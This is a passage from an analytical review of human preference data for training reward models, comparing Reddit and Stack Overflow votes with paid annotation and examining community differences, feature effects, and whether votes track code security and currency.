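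Reddit has since grown and its users have changed. Pew Research Center, which ran the 2013 survey, asked 5,511 US adults about social media between January and June 2026. The table compares the results with those in Pew's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit*, an undated chart whose totals match Pew's 2021 survey. Each number is the share of a group that ever uses Reddit, not the group's share of Reddit's users.

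| Group | 2021 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All US adults | 18% | 25% |
| Men | 23% | 27% |
| Women | 12% | 23% |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 36% | 40% |
| Ages 30 to 49 | 22% | 35% |
| Ages 50 to 64 | 10% | 18% |
| Ages 65 and older | 3% | 6% |
| High school or less | 9% | 12% |
| Some college | 20% | 27% |
| College graduate | 26% | 36% |

The gap in Reddit use between men and women was about as wide in 2021 as in 2013, then mostly closed. Assuming equal numbers of men and women in the adult population, men made up about 66% of Reddit's adult US users in 2021 and 54% in 2026. SHP's posts all date from before 2023, so the old survey is still a fair guide to the balance of men and women at the time, but a poor one for a dataset built from votes cast today.

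Some of the change may come from Pew's switch from telephone interviews to web and mail surveys in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) advises caution when comparing results from before and after the switch. Growth also seems to have stopped for now. The share of adults who use Reddit fell by one point from 2025, which is within the margin of error (Bonnett, 2026, *Americans Use YouTube More Than Any Other Social Media*).

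Reddit use now differs much more by education than by sex, with college graduates three times as likely to use the site as people who didn't go beyond high school. There was no sign of this in 2013, when MarTech's *Who Reads Reddit?* reported that 9% of internet users without a high school diploma used Reddit, compared with 6% of those with some college, a difference small enough to be chance. In 2026, Democrats and Democratic leaners were also more likely to use Reddit than Republicans and Republican leaners (32% against 20%), as were suburban residents compared with rural ones (29% against 16%). All these figures cover only the United States.

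### Stack Overflow's users

Stack Overflow surveys software developers every year. The 2025 survey had more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries, according to Stack Overflow (2026). The company recruits volunteers through messages on its site, blog posts, emails and advertisements. *Stack Overflow Survey*, a methods note from the OECD's AI policy site, warns that respondents are likely to be highly engaged users.

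A breakdown of the survey responses by country, age or experience therefore describes the developers who chose to answer, not everyone who uses the site. This bias might even make respondents more like voters, since engaged users are the most likely to have earned voting rights. The survey is less useful for SHP-2, which covers 59 Stack Exchange sites, including one for academics.

### From users to voters

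Pew counts anyone who ever uses Reddit, so a person who sometimes reads a thread from a search result counts as much as someone who votes every day. Reddit doesn't release individual votes, as Kumar and colleagues note, so outsiders can't calculate what share of users vote or how many votes come from a small group of frequent voters.

These unknowns can matter more than users' demographics. If 54% of users are men and men vote twice as often as women, men cast 70% of the votes. Frequent voters also make a dataset less diverse than its scores suggest. A comment with 200 upvotes had at least 200 voters, but the same 200 people could decide thousands of pairs across a subreddit, and the data in SHP would not reveal this.

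Stack Exchange's reputation thresholds narrow the group further. On Stack Overflow, users need about a dozen upvotes on their answers to earn full downvoting rights. Most people who can downvote an answer have therefore written things the community liked, which may make them more likely to share its tastes.

*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) points out that silent readers and people who have left a community don't contribute to the record of what it accepts. Someone who left because the answers were hostile has no influence on later scores, while the people who liked those answers keep voting.

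### Giving a model the community's name

Reddit's voters don't share a single set of tastes either. Kumar and colleagues recorded the subreddit for each preference pair in ComPRed, their Reddit dataset. They looked for communities that discuss similar topics but have different norms or values. For example, r/AskHistorians and r/History get similar questions, but only r/AskHistorians requires detailed academic answers with sources.

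The two comments in each ComPRed pair come from one thread, so no pair has votes from two communities, and the dataset can't directly show that a liberal and a conservative subreddit would choose opposite winners. Kumar and colleagues instead tested whether a model performs better when given the community.

In their first test, they trained two reward models for each group of subreddits, one with the subreddit's name in front of the question and one without it. They then trained language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs to adjust the language model itself, without a separate reward model. They call the version of DPO that includes the subreddit's name ComPO. As the judge, GPT-4 received the subreddit's name, the question and two answers, and predicted which answer would get more upvotes there.

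| Group | Subreddits | Reward model accuracy without the name | With the name | How often ComPO beat DPO without names | How often ComPO with a random name beat ComPO with the right one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 71 | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Finance | 11 | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| History | 5 | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63 | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
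| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Giving reward models the subreddit's name made them at most 1.2 points more accurate. This could mean that the communities mostly agree, or that a model can infer the community from the question. Kumar and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. They trained a classifier to predict the subreddit from the question, and ComPO's advantage was smaller when the classifier gave a higher probability to the correct subreddit.

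ComPO beat DPO more often than its results against other opponents would suggest. Both models were also compared with one trained to imitate the preferred comments, without community names. On finance questions, DPO beat this imitation model 56.1% of the time and ComPO beat it 57.0% of the time. If the results followed the Bradley-Terry model, ComPO's 56.7% win rate over DPO would imply that it beat the imitation model about 62.5% of the time. In the other groups, too, ComPO's win rate against the imitation model was less than two points higher than DPO's.

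Human judges also favored ComPO. In 717 judgments across eight subreddits, they predicted which answer would get more upvotes. They chose ComPO 46.5% of the time and DPO 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the subreddit's name helps most with communities that a language model's default output underrepresents, since earlier research found that language models lean liberal and reflect men's voices more than women's.

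The judges were an imperfect substitute for the communities. Only 58% were at least occasional users of the subreddit they judged, and their agreement was modest (0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models were also weak by current standards. For 14.2% of ComPO's responses and 18.8% of DPO's, at least one judge marked the text as gibberish or repetitive, so part of ComPO's lead may have come from writing more coherent text.

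### Predicting preferences in thousands of communities

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) covers far more communities, with 12,149 items from 6,919 subreddits, dating from December 2020 to September 2025. For each subreddit, GPT-4o summarized the 50 most upvoted posts into a profile of the community's values. It also used top comments to describe how people in a thread talked to each other. Each item has about four comments to choose from, selected to differ in popularity and emotional tone.

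The benchmark has four tasks.

| Task | What the model does | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference identification | Reads the profile and picks the comment that the community preferred | 40.3% correct (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Preference distribution prediction | Estimates how the community's preference divides among the comments | 34.5% correct on the top comment (Grok-4) |
| Community identification | Reads the comments and their shares of the preference, and picks the community from a list | 84.3% correct (GPT-4o) |
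| Community-consistent generation | Writes a reply that fits the community | Highest rating from three AI judges (DeepSeek-R1) |

Random guessing among four comments would be right 25% of the time, so even the best models had only limited success at predicting which comment won. Lin and Wei tested 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The models scored high on community identification mostly by recognizing each community's topics and wording. When Lin and Wei removed the preference shares and left only the text, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%, so the high score depended little on data about what members liked.

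DeepSeek-R1 got 9.6% of the top comments right in the distribution task, far below chance. Lin and Wei attribute such results to a weakness of reasoning models on rigid classification tasks. But they also limited every response to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text), and a reasoning model might use these up before answering.

Another problem is that the labels rely on estimated vote counts. Reddit doesn't give separate counts of upvotes and downvotes, so Lin and Wei estimated them from each comment's score, assuming that the comment had the same share of upvotes as the post above it. If 90% of the votes on a post were upvotes, a comment with a score of 40 would be assigned 45 upvotes and 5 downvotes, and one with a score of 8 would be assigned 9 and 1.

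The next step adds imaginary votes, also 90% positive, to each comment so that small samples don't produce extreme results. With ten imaginary votes each, the comments have 54 and 18 expected upvotes. Dividing each number by the total of 72 gives the label, which assigns 75% of the community's preference to the first comment and 25% to the second.

In this example, both comments have the same estimated approval rate, 90%. The first gets three times as much of the "preference" only because more people voted on it. Lin and Wei don't correct for when a comment appeared or how many people saw it, so a model could capture a community's preferences well and still fail to predict which comment got the early views. People may also rate a post and its comments differently, since an unpopular question can have an excellent answer.

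Models did worse in subreddits with fewer subscribers, which Lin and Wei link to having less data about those subreddits. The labels may also be less reliable there, because a few votes can decide which comment comes first.

### Inferring what a community accepts

Gerard and Volkova tried to do without preference labels altogether. Their method, density-guided response optimization, assumes that the responses a community accepts resemble each other. It works like this:

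1. Collect responses that a community has accepted, as shown by upvotes, replies or simply by staying up.
2. Convert each response, and the question or conversation before it, into an embedding. This is a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. For a new question, find the 150 earlier questions with the closest embeddings and take the responses to them.
4. Measure how tightly these responses cluster around each candidate answer. This is the candidate's density.
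5. Label the candidate with the higher density as the preferred one, and train a language model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

The density of a candidate is proportional to the average of

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

over the earlier responses, where d is the distance from the candidate to an earlier response and σ sets how quickly influence fades with distance. A response at a distance of σ contributes about 0.61, while one at 3σ contributes only 0.01. A candidate therefore needs many close neighbors to get a high density.

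Gerard and Volkova tested whether density reflects preferences by using it to predict the winners of SHP's test pairs. They pooled all the responses from the training pairs without marking which had won. The table compares their method with a version that uses 1,000 random responses instead of the responses to similar questions, and with a reward model that Stanford trained on SHP's labels.

| Subreddit | Random responses | Responses to similar questions | Stanford's reward model |
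| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/askhr | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/askbaking | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 51% | 57% | 72% |
| r/askhistorians | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/changemyview | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/asksocialscience | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 49% | 65% | 72% |

The pool contained losing responses as well as winning ones, so density measured how typical a response was. Typical responses won more often than not. The method came within two points of the reward model on r/askhistorians, but that subreddit had only 164 test pairs. It was 15 points behind on r/askculinary, which had 2,563.

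Accuracy was higher for pairs with a larger score ratio. Gerard and Volkova argue that this rules out a fixed bias in the method, since such a bias would not depend on how strongly voters agreed. But a fixed bias could produce the same pattern if voters shared it. If both density and voters favored longer answers, for instance, the method would be most accurate on pairs where length had given one answer a much higher vote score.

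They then trained models for eating disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and separate forums, and for Russian-language groups that document a conflict. Asking outsiders to label preferences in such communities could cause harm or misrepresent the communities. Three AI models judged the results for relevance and authenticity, and chose the new method over ordinary fine-tuning on the community's text in 53.8% to 57.6% of comparisons. For the Reddit group, the paper's text gives 58.8%, but its table gives 53.8%. On a sample of 200 examples, the AI judges' combined verdict matched the majority of three human experts 78% of the time.

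The method can fail badly when no candidate reply resembles anything the community has accepted. In one case, someone was discussing whether pharmacies could safely make their own semaglutide, a weight-loss drug. One candidate was a related question about the drug's shortage, and the other was a definition of the keto diet. Neither was good, but the method ranked the keto definition higher, and training would have treated that ranking as a preference.

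Even when the method works, it copies harmful norms along with harmless ones, so an authentic reply in an eating disorder group may be unsafe. A coordinated group can also manipulate what appears to be accepted. Gerard and Volkova advise against using the method across a whole platform, and consider it only a tool for analysis until a community has consented and has ways to object.

### Whether to pool the votes

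Kumar and colleagues argue that training one reward model on many communities averages their conflicting preferences and produces generic answers that many groups don't want. Developers may train this way because they hope to learn a broad average judgment that no single community could provide.

The researchers' own reward models provide the best evidence for pooling. Without the community's name, the models were correct about 63% to 66% of the time, almost as often as with it, even though the researchers had chosen subreddits where they expected disagreement. Stanford chose SHP's subreddits partly because their answers have some objective basis, so those subreddits should conflict less.

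The best evidence against pooling votes across communities is that human judges strongly preferred ComPO on r/Conservative, and that GPT-4 preferred answers written with the right community's name to those written with a random one. Reward models trained on one subreddit can also do poorly on others. Gerard and Volkova's results don't settle the question, because their random sample mixed kinds of questions rather than communities.

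Giving a model the community's name can improve average accuracy only slightly even if a few communities have norms sharply opposed to the others'. If a model is right 65% of the time when it follows a community's norms, it is right 35% of the time when it follows the opposite ones. Expected accuracy therefore rises by 30 points on each pair where the name switches the model from the opposite norms to the community's own. If that happened in 4% of pairs and the name had no effect on the rest, the average gain would be 1.2 points, and those pairs could all come from a handful of communities.

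Where communities do conflict, pooling their votes tends to favor the community that supplies more pairs. Suppose a large community prefers sourced answers to short ones in 70% of pairs, a small community prefers the short ones in 70%, and the large one supplies three times as many pairs. Sourced answers then win 60% of the pooled pairs. If the question doesn't reveal the community, the reward model gives sourced answers the higher reward in both communities and misranks 70% of the small community's pairs.

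When communities disagree about what makes a good answer, the model favors the side that supplies more training pairs. How many pairs a community supplies depends on how busy it is and how the developer filters its threads. In ComPRed, the gender and sexuality subreddits supply 52% of the training pairs and the history subreddits 2%. A developer can rebalance the groups or include the community's name in training. But most people who ask a chatbot a question don't name a community, so the developer still has to decide whose norms the answer should follow.

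## What kinds of answers win on Reddit compared with paid annotation

Reddit voters and paid annotators also differ in the kinds of answers they prefer. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that winning responses share in seven preference datasets, and focused on five of those datasets. They took their Reddit data from SHP-2, keeping only pairs in which the winner had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser, with at most 1,000 pairs from any subreddit. SHP-2 also includes Stack Exchange pairs, and the paper doesn't mention removing them, so some of the "Reddit" answers may come from Stack Exchange.

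The other four datasets consist of replies from language models:

- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, has conversations in which workers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies.
- PRISM has conversations between 1,500 crowdworkers and 21 models, often about contentious topics such as abortion and religion.
- Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, has sets of four replies that one model wrote to reflect different values.
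- LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better reply.

The labels also contain different amounts of information. PRISM's workers rated every reply from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment's annotators only picked the best of the four. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that this leaves the order of the other three unknown.

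### Finding the features

Earlier studies usually started with a list of traits, such as politeness or humor, and checked whether people preferred them. Movva and colleagues wanted the traits to come from the data. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert both responses to embeddings and subtract one from the other. The result represents how the responses differ.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that summarizes each difference as a list of numbers, most of them zero, and tries to rebuild the difference from the list. Each number measures one feature, and its sign shows which response has more of it. The researchers used 32 features per dataset, with about four active in a typical pair.
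3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it to name the difference. A second model applies that name to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its values.
4. Test whether the feature predicts the label when the difference in length stays the same.

The last step uses a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·z + c·l))

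Here z is the strength of the feature in A relative to B, and l is the difference in word count. The regression estimates the values of the other letters. If b is positive, responses with the feature win more often. Length has its own term, so b won't be positive just because the feature is common in longer responses.

The paper reports each effect as a change in win rate. A change of +10 points means that a response with the feature wins about 55% of the time, compared with 45% when the other response has it. (The paper's formula could also mean 60% against 50%, but its coefficients for Community Alignment fit the first reading.)

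### What wins on Reddit

The table shows 12 of the 25 Reddit features whose names passed the check.

| Feature of the comment | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs with the feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concise, direct advice that answers the question | +31 | 19% |
| Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29 | 20% |
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of actionable guidance | +10 | 18% |
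| Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| General advice, not personal anecdotes | +7 | 23% |
| No measurements, exact data or external links | +7 | 10% |
| Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 | 11% |
| Concrete, actionable advice | 0 | 15% |
| Curt, dismissive quip with no practical advice | −3 | 10% |
| Detailed, multi-sentence response with explanations | −10 | 30% |
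| Brief reply with no substance | −12 | 8% |

According to the paper's abstract, Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, but those effects are small. The two largest effects, for direct advice and long explanations, appear only in an appendix. Twelve of the 25 features have statistically significant effects, and exactly 12 have effects of 6 points or more. The effect for jokes is below 6 points, so it is probably not significant in this test.

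Even the preference for anecdotes over guidance changes few labels. If anecdotes add five wins per 100 pairs in which they occur, and they occur in 18% of pairs, they change the outcome of fewer than one pair in 100 across the dataset. The same calculation for direct advice gives about three in 100.

Some of the features seem to contradict each other. Comments do better with anecdotes instead of guidance, but also with general advice instead of anecdotes. Long explanations win under one feature name and lose under another. One reason is that a short name only roughly describes what a feature measures. Across all seven datasets, the average correlation between names and features was 0.33 before the researchers dropped the worst ones. Another reason is that a feature such as "detailed response" is hard to interpret once the regression accounts for word count.

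Preferences also differ between Reddit communities, which a single figure for the whole site doesn't show. *PrefPalette* trained a model to predict votes using 19 attributes, including humor, directness and values such as tradition, and examined how much weight the model gave each one. Verbosity mattered most in r/AskHistorians, sarcasm in r/MaliciousCompliance and supportiveness in r/raisedbynarcissists. Adding the nine attributes for style and manners raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% in r/humor, but only from 74.5% to 75.4% in r/Conservative. The weights show what the model relied on, but the direct evidence of what voters prefer is weaker. In r/AskHistorians, the correlation between verbosity and preference was only 0.12.

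### Whether the label means "helpful"

Stanford says that SHP's labels "are meant to reflect the helpfulness of one response over another". The largest effect, a preference for direct advice that answers the question, supports this, since most people would call such advice helpful. Comments without substance lose, and dismissive quips are at a slight disadvantage.

Other results fit the claim less well. The attribute labelled "concrete, actionable advice" makes no difference, and comments without exact data or links do better than those with them. A definitive answer is more helpful than a qualified one only if the certainty is justified. Encouragement is harder to judge, because someone asking about a sick pet or a bad manager may find it more useful than a list of steps.

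One problem is that most voters didn't ask the question. A reader who doesn't need to take raspberries apart loses nothing if a joke beats a good method, and may enjoy the thread more. The person who asked would probably prefer the method. In HH-RLHF, PRISM and LMArena, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies.

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) similarly describes SHP scores as a mixture of visibility, humor, community norms and helpfulness. It offered this as one explanation for the poor results of its models trained on SHP, but did not measure how much each factor contributed to the scores.

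The features can't show how much of the label reflects helpfulness, because the autoencoder is given only the responses, not the questions. The comment about raspberry stains on a dress, for example, is reasonably written but answers a different question. For comparison, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model, which predicted Reddit labels with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The named features reached 0.72, about 65% of the reward model's gain over guessing. Movva and colleagues suggest that some of the gap comes from facts about the question, such as which answer is correct.

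The analysis also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, because correctness might otherwise dominate the labels. (The appendix describes the reverse, removing pairs in which both responses are subjective, but this is presumably a mistake.) The findings therefore apply mainly to questions where tone can affect the labels, and leave out many of those on which SHP has the best chance of measuring helpfulness.

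SHP's choice of posts may also favor entertaining answers. *The Language of Approval* (2025) found that Reddit posts that invited broad discussion had about 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help. SHP's collection started from the highest-scoring posts in each subreddit, so it may contain more discussion and fewer practical problems than the subreddits do.

### Correlation and timing

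Movva and colleagues note that their features may not cause anyone's preference. Voters may like the anecdotes themselves or something about the people who tell them, such as their experience. A reward model can learn to reward anecdotes in either case.

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, faced a similar problem. The tool might select comments because they answer the question well, and those comments might also have a particular style. The researchers tested how sensitive their results were to hidden differences like this. The main findings on visibility, formality and personal experience held up, but several smaller associations did not. A 3-point effect for jokes deserves similar caution.

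SHP-2's timing rule is another possible cause. A detailed explanation takes longer to write than a quick reply, so it is more likely to be the later comment, and therefore the winner, even if voters don't care about detail. Controlling for word count removes only some of this effect, since two comments of equal length can take very different amounts of work. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* corrects for the opposite bias on Stack Overflow, which favors earlier answers.

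### Where the datasets disagree

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features don't match exactly across datasets. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features and took 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. A language model marked which response in each pair showed more of each feature. They again held length constant. The table shows the clearest conflicts between datasets.

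| Feature | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flippant joke instead of advice | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal, expressive tone | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Critical stance that emphasizes harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Preferences on Reddit and LMArena were generally similar to each other and differed from those in the three annotated datasets. The result for jokes is better evidence than the 3-point effect in the first analysis, because every dataset used the same definition.

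Reddit's preference for criticism, which Movva and colleagues call "anti-sycophantic", could help developers counter a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. In Community Alignment, by contrast, optimistic replies that left out criticism had a win rate 12 points higher. But some subreddits, such as r/changemyview, exist for people to argue with the post, and a preference for criticism there may not suit someone asking a chatbot for a recipe.

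The datasets differ less on certainty, which Reddit, LMArena and HH-RLHF all favored. Definitive answers gained 8 points on Reddit, while cautious, noncommittal replies lost 21 on LMArena and replies that expressed uncertainty lost 14 in HH-RLHF. PRISM was the exception. Definitive opinions lost 8 points there, but replies that refused to give an opinion on a controversial topic lost 14. PRISM's workers apparently wanted balanced answers about subjects like abortion or religion, which doesn't conflict with wanting firm answers about subjects like cooking.

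Not all the annotated datasets reject anecdotes and encouragement. In PRISM, generic emotional support gained 7 points over actionable advice, and impersonal advice without anecdotes lost 6. Direct, relevant answers did well across the datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared LMArena-style votes with PRISM and another annotated dataset, but not with Reddit, and found that most personality traits had similar effects in all three. One exception was politeness, which the annotations favored but the arena votes did not.

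### Audience or type of text

Unlike the annotated datasets, Reddit has volunteer voters and responses written by people. Readers may welcome a joke from a stranger in a thread but find the same joke irritating from a chatbot, so the results don't prove that Reddit's users have different tastes from annotators.

LMArena helps separate these explanations. Models wrote its replies, as in the annotated datasets, but its voters favor jokes and informality like Reddit's do, so human authorship can't be the whole explanation. People who vote for their own reasons may like a casual tone more than people who are paid to judge.

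*PrefPalette* suggests that this happens because annotators know someone will see their choices, and so may pick the respectable answer over the one they would enjoy. In its example, an annotator judging answers to a request for something to watch might choose a nature documentary over a reality show. On this view, votes show more accurately what people like. The paper doesn't test this idea, and Reddit voters face social pressures too, including seeing a comment's current score.

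Honest preferences may also be bad to train on. The strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals, which lowered a reply's win rate by 31 points. In the examples where the refusal feature was strongest, refusing was usually the right response to a toxic request, but voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe reply.

The questions differ too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined conversations in which users made claims, taken from three of these datasets. The claims in HH-RLHF were mostly about facts, Community Alignment had more claims about morals and relationships, and Chatbot Arena had more users who seemed unwilling to change their minds. A fair test of the audience's effect would show the same responses to Reddit users and paid annotators.

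A dataset can also reveal a preference only if the two responses differ on the trait in question. Reddit votes can't show whether users dislike chatbot refusals if no comment contains a refusal. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instructions, but PRISM's replies differed mainly in tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differed in content, such as luxury or budget travel. Movva and colleagues attribute this to how each project generated its replies.

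### Mixing the datasets

Developers often train one model on several preference datasets. Stanford presents the difference between SHP's human-written comments and HH-RLHF's machine-written replies as an advantage because the two datasets can complement each other. It trained its reward model, SteamSHP, on both.

Mixing Reddit and PRISM pairs causes the same problem as pooling votes from communities that disagree. On balance, Reddit pairs raise the reward for informality and PRISM pairs lower it. Based on the effects in the two feature tables, an informal response would win about 53.5% of the relevant Reddit pairs and 45.5% of the relevant PRISM pairs. In an equal mixture it would win 49.5%, so the reward model would learn almost no preference about tone, even though both groups had one.

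The signals might not cancel out, because forum comments and chatbot replies read differently. A large reward model could learn to tell them apart and reward jokes only in text that resembles a Reddit comment. A casual reply from a new language model might have features of both, so it would be hard to predict which standard the reward model would apply.

Developers can look for such conflicts and change the labels before training. Movva and colleagues did this for refusals on LMArena, reversing the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data was right on 46.2% of a benchmark's safety questions, up from 8.9%. Guessing would give 25%. Its other results did not get measurably worse. The same method could find Reddit pairs in which a joke beat useful advice, but the developer would need to read some of them before changing their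 labels, since the feature's name may not describe them well.

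## Whether votes and accepted answers track correctness

Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, so they studied what wins votes when the label can depend on taste. When a question has a correct answer, researchers can compare votes with evidence of correctness instead of another opinion. Most of these comparisons concern Stack Overflow, where a bad answer may contain code that exposes users' data or no longer runs.

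### Security

Insecure code is hard for voters to judge because it often does what the asker wanted. For example, an app might fail to connect to a server because it can't verify the server's certificate. Turning off the check lets the app connect, but also removes its protection against anyone impersonating the server.

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues collected security-related code from Android posts for *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017). Reviewers examined 1,360 pieces of code from answers and judged 420 (31%) insecure, counting only clear flaws such as a fixed encryption key or an outdated algorithm. Answers with secure code had an average score only slightly higher than those with insecure code (4.8 versus 4.4).

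Insecure answers with a security warning in the comments averaged a score of 15.5, compared with 6.2 for those without one. (Both exceed the overall average of 4.4 for insecure answers, so they must come from a different set, perhaps only code found in apps.) The warnings probably didn't attract the votes, since answers with warnings also had more views, which gave more people the chance to upvote the code or notice the flaw. Someone who writes a warning also has only one downvote, which upvotes from the people the answer helped can outweigh.

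Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, studied Java code that appeared more than once on Stack Overflow. They called an answer insecure if any of its code had a flaw from a fixed list, and secure if it used a security library without any of those flaws. They found 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones. In the table, p is the probability of a difference in ranking at least this large if security were unrelated to score.

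| Topic | Share of answers that were insecure | Average score, secure | Average score, insecure | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure web connections (SSL/TLS) | 70% | 7 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Encryption with one shared key | 46% | 5 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | 6% | 5 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Hashing, used for passwords and signatures | 29% | 5 | 14 | 0.26 |
| Random numbers | 48% | 1 | 21 | 0.04 |
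| All answers | 45% | 5 | 14 | 0.97 |

Insecure answers had almost three times the average score of secure ones, but the test showed no sign that they tended to rank higher. A few very popular answers can produce this result. For example, if three secure answers score 3, 5 and 7, and three insecure ones score 2, 5 and 35, the averages are 5 and 14. But if each secure answer is compared with each insecure one, the secure answer scores higher in four of the nine pairs, the insecure answer scores higher in four, and one pair is tied.

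The ranking matters more for preference pairs, because the label depends only on which answer has the higher score. In this sample, a higher score gave almost no information about which answer was more secure. Treating a large score ratio as a strong preference would add another problem, because the most popular insecure answers would count as some of the clearest wins.

The result for random numbers is weak evidence of a problem. It comes from about 30 answers, and there is about an 18% chance that at least one of five topics would reach p = 0.04 by luck.

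The 2019 study compared answers to different questions, while a preference pair compares answers to the same question. Threads with insecure answers had nearly twice as many views, which could account for about half the gap in average score. Secure answers might still usually outscore insecure ones in the same thread.

### Misused libraries

Security flaws are one kind of hidden error, and misuse of a library's application programming interface (API) is another. An API is the set of commands through which programmers use the library, with rules about how to call them. Code that breaks these rules may run well until something unusual happens, such as a missing file.

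In 2018, Tianyi Zhang and colleagues compared code on Stack Overflow with common patterns of use on GitHub. They found potential misuse in 31% of posts, according to *Analyzing and Supporting Adaptation of Online Code Examples* (2019). Some of these cases may be harmless, because short examples can leave out error handling to stay readable.

The 31% figure measures how common misused code is, not whether voters notice it. But it allows a rough estimate of how many labels could favor flawed answers. If 31% of answers contain misused code and these answers are spread at random, 43% of pairs contain one flawed answer and one sound one (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). If votes ignored the misuse, the flawed answer would win half of these pairs, so about 21% of all labels would favor a flawed answer over a sound one.

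### Answers that go out of date

An answer that was correct when people voted for it can be wrong by the time a model is trained on it. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for answers with comments that contained "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They found 52,177 such answers, and a manual check of a sample suggested that about 75% were obsolete.

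Answers most commonly became obsolete because software libraries and programming languages changed. But 58.4% of the obsolete answers got a comment pointing out the problem within 24 hours of being posted, so most were probably out of date from the start. In a hand-checked sample of 669 obsolete answers, users updated only 20.5%. When anyone did post an update or a new answer, it took 118 days on average.

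Acceptance was even slower to change. Askers had accepted 44.1% of the answers in the full set, and Zhang and colleagues found no case in which the asker switched to another answer after the comment. But answerers updated accepted answers somewhat more often than other answers.

Comments identify only some outdated answers. Even for Node.js, the worst-affected topic, users had flagged just 0.36% of answers. The researchers also checked 21,591 answers that mentioned RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. In 10,793 of them, a newer document had replaced the one mentioned, and authors had updated only 611 of those answers to match.

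Not every obsolete answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues judged that 63.8% of the obsolete answers in their sample could still help people who use older software. A reward model can't account for the user's version unless the question names it, so the model may learn to prefer an old method even for people who use newer software.

The study did not compare scores, so it doesn't show whether voters turn against obsolete answers. There is some reason for concern, however, because a score counts a vote from ten years ago as much as one from yesterday. If an old answer has 80 votes, a better replacement needs 81 to beat it, even if everyone who has compared the two prefers the new one.

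SHP-2's timing rule happens to give some protection against obsolete answers. It drops the pair if the old answer still has the higher score, and keeps it with the right label if the replacement has overtaken the old answer. A rule with no timing condition, like Anthropic's, would label the obsolete answer as better until the new one caught up. Neither rule helps when the newer answer is the obsolete one.

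### The accepted answer and the top score

The asker has the problem at hand and can try the solution, which most voters may never do. Zhang and colleagues found that askers were more likely than other users to report errors from running obsolete code. Acceptance can therefore reflect an actual test, but only one, on one person's computer. That test is usually early, since askers typically accept an answer within a day, according to *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021).

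A score combines the judgments of many people over several years. Some will have tried the answer with different software, and others will have found it through a search long after the asker left. Their problems may also differ slightly from the asker's.

The asker and the voters can favor different answers to the same question. *Two Perspectives on Software Documentation Quality in Stack Overflow* (Ellmann and Schnecke, 2018) shows an example.

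Burghardt and colleagues reported a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between score and acceptance. Preference pairs compare answers to the same question, and the correlation could be this low even if the accepted answer usually had the highest score on its own page. Suppose the accepted answer to a popular question scores 200 and its rival 150, while the accepted answer to an obscure question scores 3 and its rival 1. The accepted answer has the higher score both times, but across all four answers, a rejected one scores 150 and an accepted one scores 3, which weakens the correlation.

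Agreement between the asker and the voters is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, because accepting an answer attracts votes to it. *The Synergy between Voting and Acceptance of Answers on StackOverflow* (Gantayat, Dhoolia and colleagues, 2015) studied the site's first six years. According to the summary in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts* (2025), it found that once an asker had accepted an answer, users voted for it over alternatives that had previously had similar or higher scores. Without this influence, the asker and the voters would probably disagree more often.

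When votes and the accepted answer disagree, it isn't clear which is more likely to be correct. Burghardt and colleagues leaned toward the vote score, but they didn't test it against answers known to be correct. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), language models often ranked another answer above the accepted one. This is weak evidence that askers choose poorly, since the models may have their own biases.

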